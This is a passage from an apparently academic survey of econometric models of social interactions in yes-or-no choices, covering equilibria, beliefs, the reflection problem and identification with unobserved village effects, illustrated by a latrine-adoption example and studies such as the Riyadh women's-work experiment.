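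Lee and colleagues find that when everyone is connected to everyone, the problem simplifies again, and a single aggregate number describes the possible equilibria. For other networks, they give conditions for a unique equilibrium. *Uncovering heterogeneous social effects in binary choices* (Lin, Tang and Yu, 2021) uses a condition that limits the interaction coefficient multiplied by the largest weight any person gives another. With equal weights, this reduces to the familiar limit of 4 for the logit, and unequal weights make it stricter.

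Lin and colleagues also drop the assumption that the researcher knows who influences whom. They studied roommates at a Chinese university who were deciding whether to volunteer. They estimated each roommate's influence on a student from how strongly the student's choice varied with that roommate's characteristics. Influence was much stronger between similar students. Their estimates imply that putting similar students in the same room would produce more volunteering overall than assigning rooms at random.

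### Seeing what the others do

A family that watches its neighbours dig a pit does not need to guess whether they will. *A discrete-choice model with social interactions* (Soetevent and Kooreman, 2007) models small groups with complete information, whose members know one another's tastes and respond to one another's actual choices.

Complete information can produce several equilibria where incomplete information gives only one. For example, suppose two households care only about each other, with *a* = −1 and *b* = 2. If their tastes are private, there is one equilibrium, in which each builds with a probability of one half. If they know each other's tastes, a household with a taste above 1 always builds, one with a taste below −1 never builds, and one in between does what the other does. With logistic tastes, 46% of households are in between. In about 21% of pairs, both households are in between,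 so there is one equilibrium in which both build and another in which neither does. For *a* = −3.2 and *b* = 6, the share of such pairs is 82%. Blume and colleagues note that in small groups any influence of observed behaviour, however weak, can lead to several outcomes.

Soetevent and Kooreman applied their model to teenagers in almost 500 school classes from 70 schools. In their baseline estimates, classmates strongly influenced one another's truancy, and had somewhat less influence on behaviour only partly related to school. But Blume and colleagues point out that the model behind these estimates leaves out contextual effects. If pupils with troubled classmates skip school more, whether or not those classmates skip school themselves, the estimated effect of classmates' truancy includes this.

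In a village of several hundred households the two versions differ less, because the share that adopts is nearly always close to the share people expected, so few households would change their minds if they saw everyone's choice. *Econometric Inference on Large Bayesian Games with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Song 2014) bases an estimation method on this. It defines a person's hindsight regret as the compensation they would need to stay content with their choice after learning everyone's private type. In a large group where each member has little influence, this compensation is small whatever people believed beforehand. A researcher can therefore check whether choices were nearly the best responses to what others actually did, without knowing anyone's beliefs.

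The method gives a range of values for the interaction coefficient, and in Song's simulations this range almost never included zero when the true interaction was positive. Villagers may hold different beliefs, but anything they are nearly certain of must in fact be very likely. This requirement is strong in a large village, where people who think tastes are independent will feel nearly certain of the take-up rate to within a few points.

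A household might care about how many neighbours actually build, and use its forecast as the best information it has. Or the belief itself might matter to it, as when someone feels ashamed in front of neighbours they imagine to be disapproving. Chadha takes the second view and describes the result as a psychological Nash equilibrium, in which payoffs depend on beliefs and the beliefs are correct. The two views give the same answer when people respond to the average of their contacts, but differ when people follow whichever contact is most inclined to adopt. If two contacts each have an independent 50% chance of adopting, the highest expectation is 50%, but the chance that at least one adopts is 75%.

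### What people expect when someone asks them

Researchers can test whether beliefs are correct by asking people what they expect. Li and Lee (2009), in *Binary choice under social interactions*, used a survey on the 1996 US presidential election that asked people how they intended to vote and how they thought their reference group would vote. They estimated the binary-choice model twice, once with beliefs computed from the equilibrium condition and once with the beliefs people reported. The model with reported beliefs fitted the votes better and gave better predictions, both within the sample and outside it. Li and Lee rejected rational expectations, even after allowing for unobserved group conditions.

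Blume and colleagues are more cautious about what this result rules out. If friends tend to have similar tastes, a Clinton voter is right to expect more Clinton votes among her friends than a Dole voter expects among his. Li and Lee may therefore have rejected only the assumption that tastes are independent, not the assumption that beliefs are correct.

People may also assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) analysed a US survey panel during the 2008 presidential election and several statewide elections in 2010. Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20–30% in their estimates of each candidate's chance of winning. Different circles of friends can't easily explain this gap, because everyone was forecasting the same result and could read the same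 polls. If voters in 1996 also assumed that others thought as they did, their reported beliefs would fit their votes well even if those beliefs had not influenced anyone's vote.

An experiment avoids this problem by changing the beliefs of randomly chosen people. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, for 17 sessions. The men in each session came from the same part of the city and knew, on average, 15 of the 29 others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

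Bursztyn and colleagues then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The sign-up rate was 32.0% among men who had seen the figure and 23.5% among those who had not. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, 33.5% of whom signed up if they had seen the figure, compared with 21.4% if they had not. Among men who had overestimated support, the rates were 28.2% and 30.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the two groups' responses is not statistically significant either, so the evidence that the figure worked by correcting underestimates is weaker than it first looks.

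Three to five months later, 16.2% of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment, compared with 5.8% of the others. The figures were 5.8% and 1.1% for interviews, and 9.4% and 7.4% for employment, though the difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. The informed men still gave higher estimates of support among their neighbours, at 57% compared with 44%.

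Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether the men were simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a national online survey of about 1,500 men, they asked some only how many statements on a list they supported, which hides each man's view of any particular statement. This method implied 80% support for women's work, compared with 82% when they asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about the effects on family life.

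The Saudi men were wrong about one another's opinions, while *π* in the model is a belief about choices. In the national survey only 4% of the men had a wife working outside the home, and nothing in the experiment shows that they misjudged how rare this was. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view, wrongly think that most others reject it, and act against it. A belief that take-up is 4% could be self-consistent even though everybody misunderstands why it is so low. The men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged others' opinions most, so silence seems to keep the misunderstanding going.

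In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) combined studies covering 434 measured perceptions and over a million observations. They found that misperceptions about others are widespread and tend to lean towards people's own attitudes. They also found that correcting these misperceptions usually shifts beliefs and sometimes changes behaviour, though the effect on behaviour often appears only immediately afterwards.

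### What a wrong belief would do

Suppose the example village is at 90% take-up, but people notice only nine adopters in ten because some latrines stand behind walls. Households expect 81%, and 84% adopt. They then expect 76%, and 79% adopt. Take-up drops below half in the seventh round and ends at 5%. This misperception removes the high equilibrium, and missing even one adopter in twenty would be enough to do so. A survey at the end would find that villagers expected 4.6% when the true rate was 5.1%. The surveyor would reasonably conclude that beliefs were almost perfect, although the misperception caused the collapse.

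The village could also resemble the Saudi case. At 5% take-up, everyone correctly expects 5% but may wrongly think that the others would refuse a latrine under any circumstances. They would see nothing at 5% take-up to correct that mistake. A campaign could tell households that most of their neighbours would build if enough others did, but it would have to convince many households at once. If the convinced households expect 90% take-up and the rest still expect 5%, the campaign has to convince about two households in three before take-up passes the tipping point.

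Wrong beliefs also distort estimates of *b*. A researcher who assumes rational expectations uses the actual take-up rate, *p*, in place of the household's belief. Suppose beliefs follow the line *c + kp*, rising by *k* points for each point of actual take-up. The true index is then *a + bc + bkp*, so the researcher estimates *bk* instead of *b*. When people miss one adopter in ten, the estimate is 5.4 when the true value is 6. If every household expects the national average whatever its own village does, *k* and the estimate are both zero, however much households care about their neighbours. The researcher can use *bk* to predict the effect of a price cut, as long as people keep forming beliefs in the same way, but needs *b* to predict the effect of publishing the true take-up rate.

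If households' guesses scatter randomly around the right value, the scatter acts like a wider spread of tastes and shrinks the estimates of both *a* and *b*. A standard deviation of 15 percentage points would reduce the estimate of *b* from 6 to roughly 5.4. Asking people for their beliefs solves this problem, but if they project their own tastes onto others, their answers partly measure those tastes and the estimate of *b* comes out too high.

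Randomly correcting men's beliefs about others, as in Riyadh, separates the effect of those beliefs from the effect of the men's own tastes. In Bursztyn and colleagues' main estimate, each additional supporter a man learned of raised the probability that he signed up his wife by about 0.76 percentage points, so going from no supporters to all 29 would add about 22 points. At a sign-up rate of about a quarter, this corresponds to a logit coefficient of a little over 1, with a margin of error from near zero to about 2. That is well below the threshold of 4 for multiple equilibria. The conversion is rough because the estimate concerns others' opinions, not their sign-ups, and assumes that the men believed the chart they saw.

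## When do choice data reveal the strength of the interaction?

Few researchers can change people's beliefs at random, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in Riyadh. Most have to work out *b* from a survey that records who adopted a product and some facts about each household and village. For some models this is impossible, however many villages the survey covers.

### The reflection problem

The difficulty is easiest to see with an outcome that can take any value, such as a household's monthly spending on soap. Suppose that

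y = k + cx + d x̄ + Jm + error

Here y is the household's spending, x is its wealth, x̄ is the average wealth in its village, and m is the average spending it expects there. The coefficient c is the effect of the household's own wealth, d is the contextual effect, and J is the endogenous effect, the linear counterpart of *b*. The error is the household's taste, which averages zero in every village.

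If expectations are correct, m is also the village's actual average. Averaging both sides over the village then gives m = k + c x̄ + d x̄ + Jm, so

m = (k + (c + d) x̄)/(1 − J)

as long as J is below 1. Substituting this for m in the first equation gives

y = k/(1 − J) + cx + [(d + Jc)/(1 − J)] x̄ + error

A researcher who regresses spending on x and x̄ in a huge survey will estimate the coefficients of this last equation almost exactly. Suppose they are 1 on x and 1 on x̄, so c = 1. If J = 0.5 and d = 0, the formula for the coefficient on x̄ gives 0.5/0.5 = 1. If J = 0 and d = 1, it also gives 1. The constants match too if k is half as large in the case with J = 0.5. Every pair with d = 1 − 2J fits equally well, once k is adjusted in the same way.

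The two accounts of the village lead to different forecasts. Suppose a radio campaign makes every household want to spend 10 cents more. Average spending rises by 20 cents if J is 0.5, because of the social multiplier, and by 10 cents if J is 0. Manski chose the word "reflection" in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), the working paper behind the 1993 article, because the group average roughly mirrors what its members do. The average and the members' behavior move together whether or not either affects the other.

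Choice data can reveal the strength of the interaction in some linear models. Blume and colleagues explain in their 2010 survey that this requires at least one household characteristic that affects the household itself but whose village average has no direct effect on anyone. Having a baby might qualify. A family with a baby buys more soap, but its neighbours' babies presumably affect its purchases only through the neighbours' own purchases. If the researcher replaces wealth with babies in the example and knows that d is 0, the coefficient of 1 on x̄ implies that J is 0.5.

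Knowing the network can help in the same way. *Linear Social Interactions Models* (Blume, Brock and colleagues, 2013) shows that data on individuals nearly always determine the coefficients of a linear model if the researcher knows who interacts with whom. This works because a friend's friend who isn't also my friend can affect me only by changing what my friend does. The reflection problem arises in villages where everyone influences everyone else equally.

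Researchers may also be able to avoid the reflection problem if families respond to last year's average, because this year's average then depends on the whole history of the village's wealth, not just on wealth today. Manski thought researchers should be wary of relying on this, because they rarely have evidence about the timing. Some assume that people follow their contemporaries, while others assume that they follow a cohort a few years older or the previous generation. If wealth stays constant for long enough, spending stops changing and the reflection problem returns.

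### Why a yes-or-no choice is different

In the latrine example, we can write the private payoff index as *a* = k + cx + dz, where x is a household characteristic and z is a village characteristic, possibly the village average of x. A household then adopts with probability F(k + cx + dz + *b p*).

In the soap example, m rises by the same amount for every extra unit of x̄, so no regression can separate their effects. A take-up rate cannot keep rising by a fixed amount with each unit of z. If each unit added 10 points, eleven units would take a village past 100%. Take-up has to flatten out as it approaches 0 or 1, while z can keep rising or falling. Because *p* is therefore not a linear function of z, we can estimate their effects separately.

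Brock and Durlauf proved this for the logit curve in 2001. Their proof requires that household and village characteristics vary and that none is an exact linear combination of the others. Households in at least one village must differ in x, which separates c from the effects of village conditions. The village characteristics must have no upper or lower limit, and take-up must differ between villages. Under these conditions, only one set of values for k, c, d and b fits the choices.

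Brock and Durlauf's 2007 paper, *Identification of binary choice models with social interactions*, drops the assumption that the researcher knows the shape of F. Blume and colleagues give a version of that theorem, and the table lists its conditions.

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Tastes are unrelated to household and village characteristics, and to each other | Rules out sorting and unobserved village effects |
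| The median taste is zero | Separates k from the typical taste |
| Tastes are spread smoothly over a range, with no gaps | Ensures that a small change in the index changes some households' choices |
| In at least one village, x varies continuously over the whole number line | Lets the researcher trace out F and c inside that village |
| Each village characteristic varies continuously over the whole number line, and at least one affects choices | Prevents take-up from being a straight-line function of z |
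| Beliefs are self-consistent and villages are large | Lets the researcher use the actual take-up rate in place of the belief |

Again, no characteristic can be an exact linear combination of the others. The theorem determines the coefficients only up to scale, because doubling every coefficient and the spread of tastes together changes no one's choice. The researcher can still check for multiple equilibria, since *b* and its threshold double together.

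The proof starts with a single village, where every household faces the same z and the same p, so k + dz + bp is a constant, the village's intercept. Differences in adoption between households with different x therefore identify c and the curve F. Given F and c, the researcher can then calculate each village's intercept from its households' choices.

The remaining step compares villages. Suppose two sets of values, (k, d, *b*) and (k′, d′, *b*′), give every village the same intercept. Then (*b* − *b*′)*p* = (k′ − k) + (d′ − d)z in every village. If *b* and *b*′ differed, take-up would be a straight-line function of z. Because z can grow without limit while take-up stays between 0 and 1, that line would have to be flat, and take-up would be the same in every village. The 2001 conditions rule this out directly, and the 2007 conditions rule it out by requiring that a village characteristic affect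 choices. So *b* equals *b*′, and therefore d equals d′ and k equals k′.

Assuming that z has an unlimited range shortens the proof, but the result does not depend on villages with infinitely good roads, and Blume and colleagues stress that the argument does not rely only on extreme cases. The range does have to be wide enough for the relationship between take-up and z to bend.

### With nothing but village take-up rates

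Often the data record only the share of each village that adopted. Suppose all households in a village have the same private payoff index, a₀ + dz, where z is the average number of visits each household had from a health worker. With the logit curve, *p* = F(a₀ + dz + *b p*). Applying the inverse of the curve, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), to both sides gives

logit(*p*) = a₀ + dz + *b p*

This is a linear equation in a₀, d and *b*. Three villages give three equations, which is enough if nothing disturbs the rates.

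| Village | Visits (z) | Take-up rate (*p*) | logit(*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19.6% | −1.41 |
| B | 1 | 80.4% | 1.41 |
| C | 2 | 94.4% | 2.83 |

One extra visit comes with a rise in logit(*p*) of 2.82 from A to B, but only 1.42 from B to C. The visit adds d both times, so the difference of 1.40 must come from the take-up rate, which rose by 60.8 points in the first step and 14.0 in the second. The extra 46.8 points of take-up therefore raise the index by 1.40, so *b* is 3. Then d is 2.82 − 3 × 0.608, or 1, and a₀ is −2.

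We can estimate *b* from three villages only if they do not lie on a straight line when we plot take-up against *z*. Suppose villages with 0, 1 and 2 visits have take-up of 30%, 50% and 70%. Each visit adds 20 points to take-up and 0.847 to logit(*p*), so we learn only that *d* + 0.2*b* = 0.847, which is consistent with any *b*, including zero. *Linear Social Interactions Models* shows that averages alone can never determine the coefficients of a linear model, even if the researcher knows the whole network.

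Similar villages are nearly as bad for estimating *b*. With the same true coefficients, villages with 0, 0.1 and 0.2 visits per household have rates of 19.6%, 22.9% and 27.2%. These rates do not lie on a straight line, so in principle they determine *b* exactly. But if the survey overstates the middle rate by half a percentage point, the estimate of *b* is about 44, and if it understates that rate by the same amount, the estimate is 4.4. The same errors in village B would give 3.1 and 2.9.

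Half a point is a small error compared with the chance variation in tastes, which typically moves the actual rate by nearly 6 points in a neighbourhood of 48 households with an expected rate of 20%. A researcher therefore needs many villages. Regressing logit(*p*) on z and *p* gives a misleading estimate of *b*, because the luck in *p* is on both sides of the equation. Around a take-up rate of 20%, logit(*p*) rises arithmetically by about 0.0625 for each extra point of take-up. If villages differed only by luck and no household cared about its neighbours, the regression would still give a *b* of roughly 6, well above the threshold for multiple equilibria. The researcher can avoid this by computing the equilibrium rate for each possible set of coefficients and choosing the set whose rates best match the actual ones. Volpe identifies two main obstacles to estimating these models, which are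 unobserved expectations in networks of limited size and unobserved contextual effects.

### How much depends on the curve

The calculation for villages A, B and C used the logit curve and gave a *b* of 3, which is 75% of the logit threshold for multiple equilibria. With the probit curve, the same three rates give a *b* of about 2.09, which is 83% of the probit threshold. A researcher would therefore reach similar conclusions with either curve.

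The village rates can't show that either curve is right, however. If *b* is 3, then logit(*p*) − 3*p* = a₀ + dz in every village. The left side always rises with *p*, so it is the inverse of some S-shaped curve. A researcher who used that curve would fit every village perfectly with *b* equal to zero. In this rival account, households ignore one another, but so many are close to indifferent that one extra visit changes many decisions. The density of tastes would peak at 1, compared with 0.25 for the logit. If *b* is above 4, logit(*p*) − *bp* falls over part of the range of *p* and the rival account can break down, which is one way multiple equilibria help reveal the interaction.

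Household-level data settle this question. Families in the same village face the same take-up rate, so comparing richer families with poorer ones shows the shape of F while the influence of neighbours stays fixed. If tastes had the sharp peak that the rival account requires, adoption would jump over a narrow range of wealth within each village.

Data on households also reveal differences in take-up that village averages hide. Suppose the index is x − 4 + 3*p* in two villages where average wealth x is 2. In one, every household has a wealth of 2, and take-up is 19.6%. In the other, half the households have 0 and half have 4, and take-up is 42%. A family with a wealth of 2 would have a 20% probability of adopting in the equal village and 32% in the unequal one. Average wealth is the same in both, so in the model the difference comes from the neighbours' take-up. This is evidence of an interaction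 only if inequality has no direct effect on the family, and economic theory gives no reason to assume that.

Manski considered a researcher who does not know the shape of the function linking behaviour to its causes, and groups that each have one equilibrium. He proved that choices then cannot reveal a group's influence if the characteristics that define groups determine those that affect behaviour, are determined by them, or are unrelated to them. He left open whether knowing something about the function in advance would help. He also warned that a regression may produce an estimate even when the data cannot identify the effect, because errors in the measured group average make it appear to vary independently of the other variables.

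Blume and colleagues accept that many identifying assumptions do not come from economic theory, but they don't think this makes the estimates worthless. Their example is a city where the income ranges of different neighbourhoods don't overlap. If outcomes are better in richer neighbourhoods, a neighbourhood effect would explain this, but so would an effect of family income that jumped exactly at the income boundaries between neighbourhoods and was flat in between. No data from this city could exclude the second explanation. Blume and colleagues consider it much less plausible than a smooth effect of income, and think such judgements are a normal part of science.

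They also argue that the linear model is the unusual case. Almost any small bend in the relationship removes the reflection problem, so its presence in a straight-line model may be of little relevance to real villages. In an actual survey, though, a small bend provides only a little information, as with the villages at 19.6%, 22.9% and 27.2%. A precise estimate of *b* from villages that all have similar take-up should make a reader suspicious, since the precision probably comes mostly from the curve the researcher chose.

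Researchers can rely less on the curve if something shifts one household's payoff without directly affecting other households' payoffs. *Rationalization and Identification* (2016) shows that in discrete games, such exclusion restrictions, together with enough variation, can determine both the payoff functions and the distribution of private information without assuming a formula for either. A voucher that a charity gives out by lottery is a good candidate, because a neighbour's voucher probably matters to me only if it changes what the neighbour does. If the share of households with vouchers differs between villages, take-up differs for a reason unrelated to z.

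### Not knowing who the neighbours are

Manski showed what can happen when the researcher does not know which households make up each reference group. Suppose a researcher guesses that families compare themselves with others of the same wealth and religion, computes the take-up rate in each such category, and regresses each family's choice on that rate, wealth and religion. Whatever the real causes are, the coefficient on the rate will be 1, and wealth and religion will appear to have no effect, because the category's average is the best prediction of a family's choice from its wealth and religion. The researcher might conclude that families copy one another perfectly, even if only wealth matters.

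The same difficulty affects the binary model. If families care about the 48 households around them and the researcher uses the rate for a village of 480, the estimated *b* describes a group that nobody responds to. *Linear Social Interactions Models* acknowledges that full knowledge of the social structure, which most applied work assumes, "may be conceptually untenable". It shows that in linear models partial knowledge is sometimes enough, such as knowing who has ties but not how strong they are, but that identification fails with no prior knowledge.

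Later work tries to recover the peers from the choices. In *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (2025), each person pays attention to only some of their potential peers, and the researcher does not see which. In one example, four observed probabilities depend on six unknowns, so the data can't determine them all. If the researcher can assume that one of two particular people is always among the active peers, the unknowns have a single solution, and the researcher can also tell from the data which of the two it is. This assumes less than knowing the whole group, but the researcher still needs outside information to justify it.

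Comparing villages also requires *b* to be the same in all of them, or at least within groups of them. *Social Interactions Models with Latent Structures* (2026) relaxes this by letting the model's coefficients differ between unobserved clusters, which the researcher estimates jointly with the coefficients. The data must then vary enough within each cluster to estimate its coefficients.

### When people choose their village

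The theorems assume that tastes are unrelated to where people live. Suppose instead that families who dislike using the fields tend to move to places where most people have latrines. Then villages with high take-up have residents who are keener on latrines, and take-up there would be high even if nobody cared what the neighbours did. If the average taste rises by *s* as the take-up rate goes from 0 to 1, the index is *a* + (*b* + *s*)*p* plus a taste that averages zero, and the researcher estimates *b* + *s*. With *b* = 1 and *s* = 3.5, the estimate is 4.5, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that several equilibria were possible. Having data from a wide range of villages and using the correct curve would not help, because the sorting follows the same curve as the interaction.

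*Linear Social Interactions Models* argues that the bias from sorting depends on what people knew when they formed their ties. Families that settled in a village generations before anyone offered them a latrine could not have chosen it for its latrine take-up, so the bias from sorting is probably small. Young couples choosing where to live, or borrowers choosing whom to join in a loan group, know much more about their own tastes and the people they are joining. In such cases the researcher also has to model the decision to join and use that model to correct for who joins.

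## What if villages differ in ways the data do not record?

Even without sorting, two villages that look identical in a survey can differ in features it does not record, such as how firm the soil is or whether the mason is honest. Let u, the unobserved village effect, be the combined effect of these features on the index. It is the same for every household in a village. The index is now k + cx + dz + *b p* + u, where x describes the household and z the village, as before.

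### Why *b* is lost

The same index can be written in two ways:

k + cx + dz + *b p* + u

= k + cx + dz + 0 × *p* + u′, where u′ = u + *b p*

Every household in a village faces the same take-up rate *p*, so *b p* is constant within the village, and choice data can't separate it from the village effect *u*. A researcher who sets *b* to zero and adds the original *b p* to *u* fits every choice exactly as well, and any other value of *b* also works with a matching change in *u*. Brock and Durlauf proved this in *Identification of binary choice models with social interactions*.

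Bhattacharya and colleagues make the same point by counting. Comparing households within each of their eleven Kenyan villages gives eleven village intercepts, but there are twelve unknowns, the eleven village effects and *b*.

The take-up rates of the three villages in the last section (19.6%, 80.4% and 94.4%) fit both *b* = 3 with no village effects and *b* = 0 with village effects of 0.59, 2.41 and 2.83. In the village with 80.4% take-up, a small price cut would bring in almost twice as many households if *b* = 3 as if *b* = 0.

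The researcher can still learn c and the curve F from comparisons within a village, as before. A survey can therefore show how a household responds to price when its neighbours' behaviour stays fixed, but not how much that behaviour affects the household's choice.

Unrecorded village effects bias the estimate of *b* even when they are unrelated to anything in the survey. Suppose nobody cares about the neighbours, so the true *b* is zero, and villages near 20% take-up differ only in the village effect *u*. A regression of logit(*p*) on *p* still gives a *b* of about 6. Chance variation in tastes produces the same error for the same arithmetical reason, but it shrinks as villages grow, while a village effect does not.

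### Watching the same villages over time

If a researcher surveys the same villages twice and u has not changed, subtracting one year's intercept from the other's removes it. What remains is

change in intercept = e × (change in z) + *b* × (change in *p*)

where e is the effect of a village characteristic that varies over time. Suppose that two villages each get one more health-worker visit per household between surveys. In one, take-up rises from 19.6% to 80.4%. In the other, which has firmer soil that nobody recorded, it rises from 80.4% to 94.4%. These are the same two steps as between villages A, B and C in the last section, so the same arithmetic gives a *b* of 3. The soil has dropped out.

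Blume and colleagues show more generally that if the conditions of the earlier identification theorem hold in every period, panel data determine c, e and *b* up to scale. They don't determine k, or the effect of any village characteristic that never changes, such as distance to the river, because subtraction removes those as well.

A village that jumps between equilibria would be especially informative. If take-up in the example village goes from 5.3% to 90.1% and nothing else about the village changes, the logit of take-up rises by 5.09. Dividing this by the change in take-up, 0.848, gives *b* = 6.

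The method fails when u changes. Suppose an unrecorded sanitation campaign reaches the first village between the surveys and adds 0.5 to its index. Take-up there rises to 90.0% instead of 80.4%, and the same calculation gives a *b* of 3.9. Campaigns, new roads and new officials often change take-up, so u is least likely to be constant in the years with the most informative changes.

Beliefs may also lag behind take-up in those years. Suppose households in the example village first expect 50% take-up, then expect the previous round's rate. Take-up falls from 37.8% to 28.2% between the second and third rounds. A researcher who assumes that households correctly expected each round's rate would estimate *b* at about 4.5, when it is really 6.

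Problems can also arise at the household level, for example if a charity visits the families that did not build last year, so that this year's visits depend on last year's choices. Bonhomme, Dano and Graham, in *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate*, studied a yes-or-no covariate of this kind without restricting how people permanently differ. In most models, including the logit, the data do not determine its coefficient, however many periods they cover.

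### When the better-placed villages do worse

Two further results from Brock and Durlauf's 2007 paper need only one survey. They rely on patterns that only a strong interaction could produce, and do not estimate *b*.

Suppose *b* is 6 everywhere and all villages have the same kinds of household, but the private payoff index is −3.0 in villages near the road and −3.2 in remote ones. Take-up can settle at 7.1% or 92.9% in a village near the road, and at 5.3% or 90.1% in a remote one. If the village near the road is at 7.1% and the remote one is at 90.1%, the village near the road has far lower take-up despite its higher private payoff. Blume and colleagues call this a pattern reversal.

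Without multiple equilibria, the road could not cause a reversal. Raising a village's index lifts its whole curve, so a single crossing with the 45-degree line moves up. But a difference in u could still explain this pair of villages. With *b* = 0, the remote village's u would have to be about 5 higher than the other's, a large but possible difference.

The theorem therefore compares averages over many villages and restricts u. It assumes first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that for any level of u, the share of villages above that level is at least as large among the better-placed villages as among the others. Unrecorded advantages thus tend to go with recorded ones. If 30% of villages near the road and 60% of remote villages are at their high equilibrium, average take-up is 33% near the road and 56% in the remote villages. Under the assumption, only multiple equilibria can make average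 take-up higher in the remote villages, apart from sampling error. The interaction must be positive and above the threshold, though we cannot tell how far above.

Charities are a threat to this argument because they often choose remote villages. If a charity still supplies cheap concrete rings there, remote villages have a higher u and the assumption is false. If the charity left ten years ago and changed only what people expect of one another, the assumption can hold, and the reversal still counts as evidence. Researchers can't tell these cases apart without survey data on past projects.

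The pattern is also hard to find, because one group of villages has to be better placed on every recorded characteristic, and in many pairs each is better on some and worse on others. If no reversal appears, nothing can be inferred about *b*, since villages with a strong interaction may all have reached the equilibria one would expect.

Blume and colleagues describe a version for groups that people choose. It assumes that better groups tend to attract people who are keener for their own reasons, as good teachers might attract able pupils. This sorting widens the better group's advantage, so a reversal is again a sign of multiple equilibria.

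### Two peaks in the distribution of take-up

The other result concerns how take-up rates are spread among villages with the same recorded characteristics. It assumes that the distribution of u has one peak, with most villages middling and fewer very favourable or very unfavourable. According to Blume and colleagues, the distribution of take-up rates then also has one peak if there is no interaction, and more than one if the interaction is strong enough to produce multiple equilibria.

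Researchers should not pool villages with different characteristics, because villages near the road and remote ones could form two peaks in take-up even if each group had only one equilibrium. Two equilibria also don't always produce two peaks, since two overlapping clusters can look like one.

A third caution is that the S-shaped curve can produce two peaks by itself. Suppose *b* is zero, so no household cares what the others do, the typical index is zero and u follows a normal distribution. Under the logit curve, the distribution of take-up across villages has two peaks whenever the standard deviation of u exceeds about 1.41. With a standard deviation of 2, the peaks are at 2% and 98%. Very favourable villages pile up near 100% because take-up can't go any higher.

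The gap between the peaks is better evidence of an interaction. When households differ only in their private tastes and *b* is 6, no stable equilibrium lies between 21% and 79%, whatever the village effect u. With no interaction and a standard deviation of 2 for u, about half of all villages would be in that range. Chance variation in small villages and differences in wealth within villages blur the edges of the gap, but an empty middle is difficult to produce without an interaction if u has a single peak. If some villages are on sand and the rest on clay, and the data do not record which, u has two clusters and the middle can be empty even without an interaction.

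An older approach uses the size of the variation instead of its shape. Blume and colleagues describe a 1996 study of crime rates across American cities by Edward Glaeser, Bruce Sacerdote and José Scheinkman. In their model, some people always obey the law, some always break it, and the rest copy the person before them in a line. If half the people copy, the variance of the crime rate is three times what independent choices would give. The same copying would raise the standard deviation of take-up from 1.8 points to 3.2 in a village of 480 households with 20% take-up. A village effect with a standard deviation of only 0.2 would add more variance than the copying does. Glaeser and his co-authors knew about this problem, and one of their responses was to assume a generous amount of unrecorded variation and check whether any excess variance remained.

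### Using recorded differences as a guide to unrecorded ones

Bhattacharya and colleagues need a value for *b* to predict what a subsidy would do, so they make a stronger assumption. They suppose that each village has underlying factors that affect both its households' recorded characteristics and u. For example, a fishing village might be richer and also have more mosquitoes. Village averages of wealth, education and other recorded characteristics then stand in for these factors. The researchers also assume that the rest of u, which they call e, is normally distributed and unrelated to anything recorded.

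The researcher estimates two probits. The first explains purchases of bed nets by each household's price and characteristics, the village averages and the village take-up rate. The second replaces everything that varies only between villages with a separate intercept for each village. In the first, e acts like extra variation in tastes, which divides every coefficient by √(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of e. In the second, the intercepts absorb e. The researcher can therefore calculate σ by comparing the two price coefficients. If they were −0.48 and −0.50, for example, σ would be about 0.29. The researcher then scales up the first probit's estimate of *b* and works out each village's effect from its intercept.

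This needs many villages, because e averages out only across villages, and the Kenyan data have eleven. A more basic difficulty is that the averaging holds take-up fixed while e varies, but Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that villagers know e, so villages with a high e have higher take-up. If *b* is really zero and villages near 20% take-up differ only in e, the take-up rate is an almost perfect measure of e, and the first probit would give it a coefficient of 3.6 or more, above the probit threshold of 2.51. The two price coefficients would also nearly agree, so σ would seem to be about zero. Bhattacharya and colleagues' application uses an iterative version that imposes the equilibrium condition, and they regard the identification argument as the same. The method seems safest where the recorded averages explain nearly all the differences between villages, leaving e small.

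Krauth (2004), in *Simulation-based estimation of peer effects*, assumes that group members resemble each other as much in unrecorded characteristics as in recorded ones, and attributes any further similarity in their choices to influence. The reason for this assumption is that survey questions may be roughly a random selection of everything that matters. If people pick their friends by the same traits that surveys record, recorded similarity is an upper limit on unrecorded similarity, so the method gives a lower limit on influence. Krauth applied it to smoking among young people and found friends much less influential than simpler methods suggest.

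I expect the opposite bias in a village. Neighbours differ in income and schooling, which surveys record, but share the same soil and masons. The estimated influence of neighbours would then include some of the soil's effect. The method also assumes no contextual effects.

### Comparing people in the same village

If u is the same for everyone in a village, a researcher can remove it by comparing neighbours with each other. Volpe does this with different types of people. Let types 1 and 2 be richer and poorer households, with take-up rates p₁ and p₂, and let J₁₂ be the effect of type 2's expected take-up on type 1, and so on. Under the logit curve,

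logit(p₁) = h₁ + u + J₁₁p₁ + J₁₂p₂

logit(p₂) = h₂ + u + J₂₁p₁ + J₂₂p₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

logit(p₁) − logit(p₂) = (h₁ − h₂) + (J₁₁ − J₂₁)p₁ + (J₁₂ − J₂₂)p₂

and u is gone. Volpe proves that the three differences on the right have only one possible set of values, provided that the two take-up rates vary enough between villages and don't move in a fixed straight-line relation. There is no restriction on how u relates to the recorded characteristics.

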